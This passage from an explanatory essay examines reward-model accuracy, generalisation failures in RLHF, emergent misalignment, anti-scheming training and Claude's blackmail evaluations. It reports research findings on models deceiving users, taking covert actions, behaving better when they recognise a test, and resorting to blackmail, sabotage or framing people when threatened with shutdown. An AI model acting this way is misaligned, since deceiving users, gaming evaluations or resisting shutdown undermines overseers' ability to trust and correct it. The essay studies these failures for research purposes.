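The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The second correlation is negative partly because of the compressed model, which the researchers had built to be accurate and uninformative. The reward model in the first row is more telling, because a benchmark made of UltraFeedback answers would rank it first among the trained ones shown, although it was the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Reward models of this kind trained the policy poorly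 and tended to cause over-optimisation.

Accuracy still matters. With long enough training, a less accurate reward model reaches its limit sooner, and the true reward may then fall. A reward model with high variance can also be wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own scores most but not the true reward. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy.

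### Where reward-model accuracy is good evidence

Best-of-N avoids most of these difficulties. It depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores also picked better answers to code and mathematics problems for one 13-billion-parameter model. Le and colleagues had Llama reward models choose the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Training on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR gave 72.1% pairwise accuracy and a 48.9% rate of choosing the best answer, compared with 69.6% and 45.2% for naive training.

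This makes it possible to check the inference by Kirk and colleagues that best-of-16 lost ground on news because of the SFT model. Their reward model's accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit comparisons to 71.6% on news. If true quality and reward scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, pairwise accuracy and the average gain from choosing among 16 answers are

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho, \qquad \text{gain} \approx 1.77\,\rho\,\sigma$$

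where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among the 16. An accuracy of 75.8% implies a correlation of 0.72 and a gain of 1.28σ, and 71.6% implies 0.63 and 1.11σ. The benefit of selection therefore shrinks by about 13%. If $\sigma$ is half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale, this costs about two points of win rate. RLHF and SFT lost between 10 and 32 points in the researchers' small check with 25 prompts, so if best-of-16 lost a similar amount, most of it did come from the SFT model.

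The calculation assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the 16 candidates as on the labelled pairs. But summaries by one model are probably more alike than summaries from several sources, and harder to rank. People could test the assumption by labelling a few hundred pairs of these candidates. The accuracy figure is much less useful for explaining the RLHF policy's behaviour, because that policy wrote its news summaries without the reward model, and any errors it had picked up came from training on Reddit posts.

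Reward-model transfer also matters when developers use a reward model to label new data. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes eight answers to each new prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. Here the explicit reward model, which was more accurate on new datasets, did produce the better policy. The experiment used one small base model and reported no error bars, but it measured the performance of the trained policy, which accuracy tables leave out.

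Researchers who can't train many policies can still test the reward model's accuracy on a policy's own answers. They can save answers to unfamiliar prompts at several points in a single RLHF run and ask people to compare them in pairs. If the reward model agrees with people as often on late answers as on early ones, over-optimisation is less likely to explain the policy's results on those prompts. If agreement falls towards 50%, the reward model's accuracy on older pairs no longer shows what the policy has learned.

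## From preferred answers to aligned behaviour in new situations

If a reward model's ratings still match people's preferences on a policy's latest answers, the policy is probably still producing answers that people like. Developers also want to know whether an assistant will act as intended in situations nobody tested, including tasks beyond writing answers, such as handling a company's email. How much a higher win rate on unfamiliar prompts helps them predict this depends on what could go wrong.

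An assistant trained on English career questions can be less capable in a new situation, such as when it gives muddled advice in Swahili. It can also stay capable but pursue an unintended aim, for example by giving clear, well-informed advice that always steers users to the same training provider. Or it can behave differently when a situation looks like a test and steer only real users to that provider.

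Preference benchmarks are best at detecting lost ability, because muddled answers lose comparisons. If a model has an unintended aim, its win rate falls only if the judge can see that aim in a single answer and dislikes it. For example, a judge comparing two lists of career advice can't know that the model recommends the same provider in a hundred other lists. If the model can tell benchmark prompts from real ones, no benchmark score can rule out that it behaves differently with real users.

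Saying that a model pursues an aim does not imply that it plans or wants anything. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures of capability from capable behaviour that goes against a developer's intentions. They built models that fail on new prompts despite being able to answer them, and they explain the failures without appealing to planning.

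### Reinforcement learning as selection among policies

The explanation starts from a model that behaves like a mixture of $N$ simpler policies:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x) + w_2\,\pi_2(y\mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x)$$

Each component $\pi_i$ has its own habits for each kind of prompt, and the weight $w_i$ is the probability that the model answers with that component. The weights depend on adjustable numbers $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_N$, one per component. Each weight is the exponential of its component's number, divided by the sum of all $N$ exponentials so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose reinforcement learning can change only these numbers. If $r_i$ is the average reward of component $i$ on the training prompts and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the whole mixture, training changes them at the rate

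$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

so $\eta_i$ rises for components that earn more than the average and falls for the rest. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the weight of every component that earns less than the highest training reward eventually falls to zero. The equation contains nothing about how a component behaves on other prompts.

They also proved that when several components tie for the highest reward, training widens the lead of the one with the largest starting weight. Suppose two components summarise forum posts equally well, but only one is reliable on contracts. The unreliable one starts with a weight of 40%, the reliable one with 20%, and a third component, which writes worse summaries, with 40%. By the time training has reduced the third component to 2%, the unreliable one has 84% and the reliable one 14%, although both earned the same reward. The win rate on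 new forum posts would have risen throughout.

To see whether real language models behave this way, the researchers put a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a school science dataset. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, two policies. In one, the model introduces itself as Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. In the other, it introduces itself as Bob, refuses under label A and answers correctly under label B. After SFT on 1,500 examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

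The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Over five seeds, its average accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model can't have lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained on label B instead, accuracy under label A collapsed. The table, which gives accuracy in per cent, shows the same pattern in larger models.

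| Model | Trained label, before | Trained label, after | Other label, before | Other label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0 | 63.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 | 79.1 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 | 91.8 | 44.3 | 0.0 |

The test questions were new to the models. Testing Gemma 3 1B only on questions with label A would have shown a 23-point gain and no sign of a problem.

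The effect doesn't depend on the labels or the names. In one variant, the researchers removed the labels and used two sets of questions, one on reading and one on science. Training on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17.2% to 34.3% and cut accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero. In another variant, the only outward difference between the two policies was whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Under label B, reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Under label A, Chinese reasoning still rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

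More varied training didn't solve the problem either. One experiment used six labels and 20 components, each of which answered under three labels. Training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on those to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the other three. In a further experiment, the labels were years, and each component refused all questions from after its cutoff year. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who retrained an assistant every year on the latest requests could see each update succeed and still have an assistant unprepared for the next year's requests.

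These results depend on what the researchers put into the mixture. No component answered under every label, so reinforcement learning had no general policy to select. If there had been one, it would have earned as much reward under label A as Alice did, and which of the two training favoured would have depended on their starting weights. Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction "deliberately simple" and say that it may not closely resemble natural failures. They relaxed its artificial features one at a time but found it hard to relax them together. Their experiments show that a gain on the training distribution can accompany a collapse outside it, but not how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

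A less artificial experiment also suggests that a model's starting point matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models before alignment fine-tuning on documents about a model spec, which is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the spec. Examples of good behaviour can fit several sets of values, and earlier training affects which set the model applies in new situations.

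### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also introduce bad behaviour where a developer would have no reason to look for it. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of questions unrelated to coding about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

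In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), the management scholar Carlos Carrasco-Farré points out that the researchers caused this deliberately and that commercial assistants don't behave this way by default. He adds that the rate reached about 50% in some newer models, and that misaligned answers were more common when the prompt had the same format as the training data. Such a model may also still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Refusal tests, on which the PPO model of Janiak and colleagues did well, could therefore miss the problem.

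The effect also occurs with training data other than code and with methods other than SFT. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed account of this work.

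They traced the behaviour to a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. This looks similar to the selection that Barzdukas and colleagues engineered, since fine-tuning seems to have amplified something the model had already learned in pre-training. Good behaviour spread just as easily, with training on another 120 examples, this time of secure code, bringing the measured misalignment back to 0%.

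The effect is more certain than its exact rate, which depends on the questions asked. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using eight answers to each of 168 unrelated prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested models on 24 of the original questions, 320 questions about harm and 1,414 ordinary user questions. The original questions almost always produced the most misalignment, so Betley's 20% probably overstates how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

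The share of answers counted as misaligned also depends on the judge model and threshold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, varied both on the same answers and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.5% were. Some of the misalignment in other studies may therefore come from fine-tuning on any unusual data, which can weaken earlier safety training, rather than from the harmful content. Because models and judges differ between studies, we can't correct for this by subtracting five points from the other rates.

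Even with these corrections, testing only near the training task can miss emergent misalignment. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant to write code and then compares answers to unfamiliar coding prompts is testing out of distribution in the usual sense. The win rate on those prompts could rise while the assistant's answers to questions about marriage or money get worse.

### Anti-scheming training

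The best evidence that a trained behaviour can carry over widely comes from a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because a secret agenda is hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

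Versions of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, were trained to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse if it can't comply. The hope was that a model reasoning from principles could apply them in situations its training examples don't cover.

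The test was much broader than most comparisons of alignment methods. It used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these with different methods and for different uses, so that they wouldn't resemble the training environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These rates measure what the models did, so they don't depend on which answers a judge prefers.

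But the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed remarks about being in an evaluation from the reasoning the models write before acting, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Anti-scheming training also made the models more likely to recognise tests, as did ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities.

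If $p$ is the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, the measured rate of covert actions is

$$c = p\,c_{\text{aware}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{unaware}}$$

where $c_{\text{aware}}$ and $c_{\text{unaware}}$ are the rates with and without that recognition. Suppose training left $c_{\text{unaware}}$ unchanged for o3 and only raised $p$. Since awareness makes covert actions rarer, $c_{\text{unaware}}$ must be at least as high as the original average of 13%. For the total to fall to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognise the test in at least 97% of runs, even if it never acted covertly in those runs.

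Awareness alone is unlikely to explain that, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the calculation treats all environments alike. If most covert actions came from a few conspicuous environments, the model would need to recognise only those. A better check would compare the rate of covert actions before and after training in each environment, counting only runs in which the reasoning doesn't mention a test. Even this would not exclude runs in which the model recognised the test but didn't mention it in its written reasoning.

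OpenAI also measured deception in conversations representative of real use, such as ChatGPT claiming to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Anti-scheming training reduced this from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% cut, compared with a 97% cut in o3's covert actions. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements used different methods. It does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but says awareness of being tested may be one factor. The 14.2% figure may matter more to developers because these conversations are closer to what users will experience.

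The problem could grow as models improve. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier models can tell artificial tests from real use, and reports of models reasoning about how a grader would score them. Most preference benchmarks are easy to recognise because their prompts are public, short and unconnected to any real user's work.

### Training near the test and far from it

Preference training has failed to carry over to new situations in at least one prominent case. In fictional scenarios where engineers planned to shut a model down, models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was chat-based RLHF data without any tool use. They concluded that this was enough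 for chat, but not for settings where the model reads emails and acts on its own. The model was still able to write a competent threat, so it hadn't lost ability. In their view, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

They compared several remedies by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 and measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across these three tests.

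| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an assistant turning down an opportunity very like those in the tests, yet misaligned behaviour fell by only seven points. Selecting examples with the reward model from Claude's RLHF training worked even less well. The researchers believe this reward model wasn't well calibrated on good behaviour in this setting. An assistant that learned to score well with it would have had little guidance on blackmail.

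The advice data were the least like the tests, because in the data a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice in a chat, whereas in the tests the assistant faces the dilemma and has to act. The quality of the advice was essential. Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

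Training on scenarios like the tests suppressed the measured behaviour but did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, shows the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero after training on test-like scenarios, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

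Other data unlike the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts used in reinforcement learning and varied the accompanying instructions more. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the tests improved somewhat faster.

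These results come from a developer studying its own models with its own tests, and most of the experiments used small or mid-sized models. They still give a useful criterion for judging any alignment method, which is how much the training data differs from the test scenarios. An improvement after very different training is better evidence that the model has learned something general, because an improvement after similar training may be confined to similar scenarios. Comparisons of RLHF and SFT on preference benchmarks seldom make this distinction, because they rarely measure how far the training prompts are from the test prompts.

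### What a varied set of tests can support

Most knowledge about complicated systems comes from finite tests, and a developer can argue that the same is true of assistants. Suppose she could draw 180 kinds of situation at random from all those her assistant will encounter, and it behaved well in every one. She could then be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1.7% of all kinds. With only 26 kinds, the limit would be 11%. On this view, the anti-scheming results are evidence of alignment, and broader tests would strengthen that evidence.

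The objection is that nobody can draw such a sample. Some of the situations don't exist yet, like the questions for 2027 in the experiment with years. A model that responds to signs of a test may behave well in all 180 cases because they are tests. Infinitely many policies agree on any finite set of prompts but differ elsewhere, so passing the tests can't single out the intended one. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.5's rate of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

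Both sides can accept that a varied set of tests can make misbehaviour improbable in similar situations without ruling it out in a kind of situation that no test covers. They disagree about how misbehaviour is distributed. If it usually comes from something that affects the whole model, like the pattern behind emergent misalignment, it should show up in many situations, and a few dozen varied tests have a good chance of finding it. Thousands of tests can miss it if it depends on particular features of a situation, as with Alice and Bob.

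Researchers can test for this kind of dependence with two versions of a task that differ in one feature. Swapping the labels on a single ARC-Easy question would have revealed it in the models of Barzdukas and colleagues. For an assistant, the pairs could contrast a real company with an invented one, a chat with an email account, or a benchmark request with the same request inside a long working conversation. If behaviour changes when it shouldn't, the average score across the original tests poorly predicts behaviour in new situations. If behaviour stays the same, the developer has ruled out dependence on that feature for those tasks, but still has to identify other features to test.

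Preference benchmarks could include such pairs too, but they would have to record what the assistant did as well as which answer a judge preferred. A win rate can stay at 60% while an assistant becomes more honest in one version of a task and less honest in the other. Gupta and colleagues argue more generally that claims about behaviour, its practical impact and its internal causes each need their own kind of evidence. A higher win rate on new prompts directly supports only a claim about which answers a judge prefers. Claims about honesty or restraint need tests of those behaviours, and a claim about the model's aims also needs evidence of what causes the behaviours.
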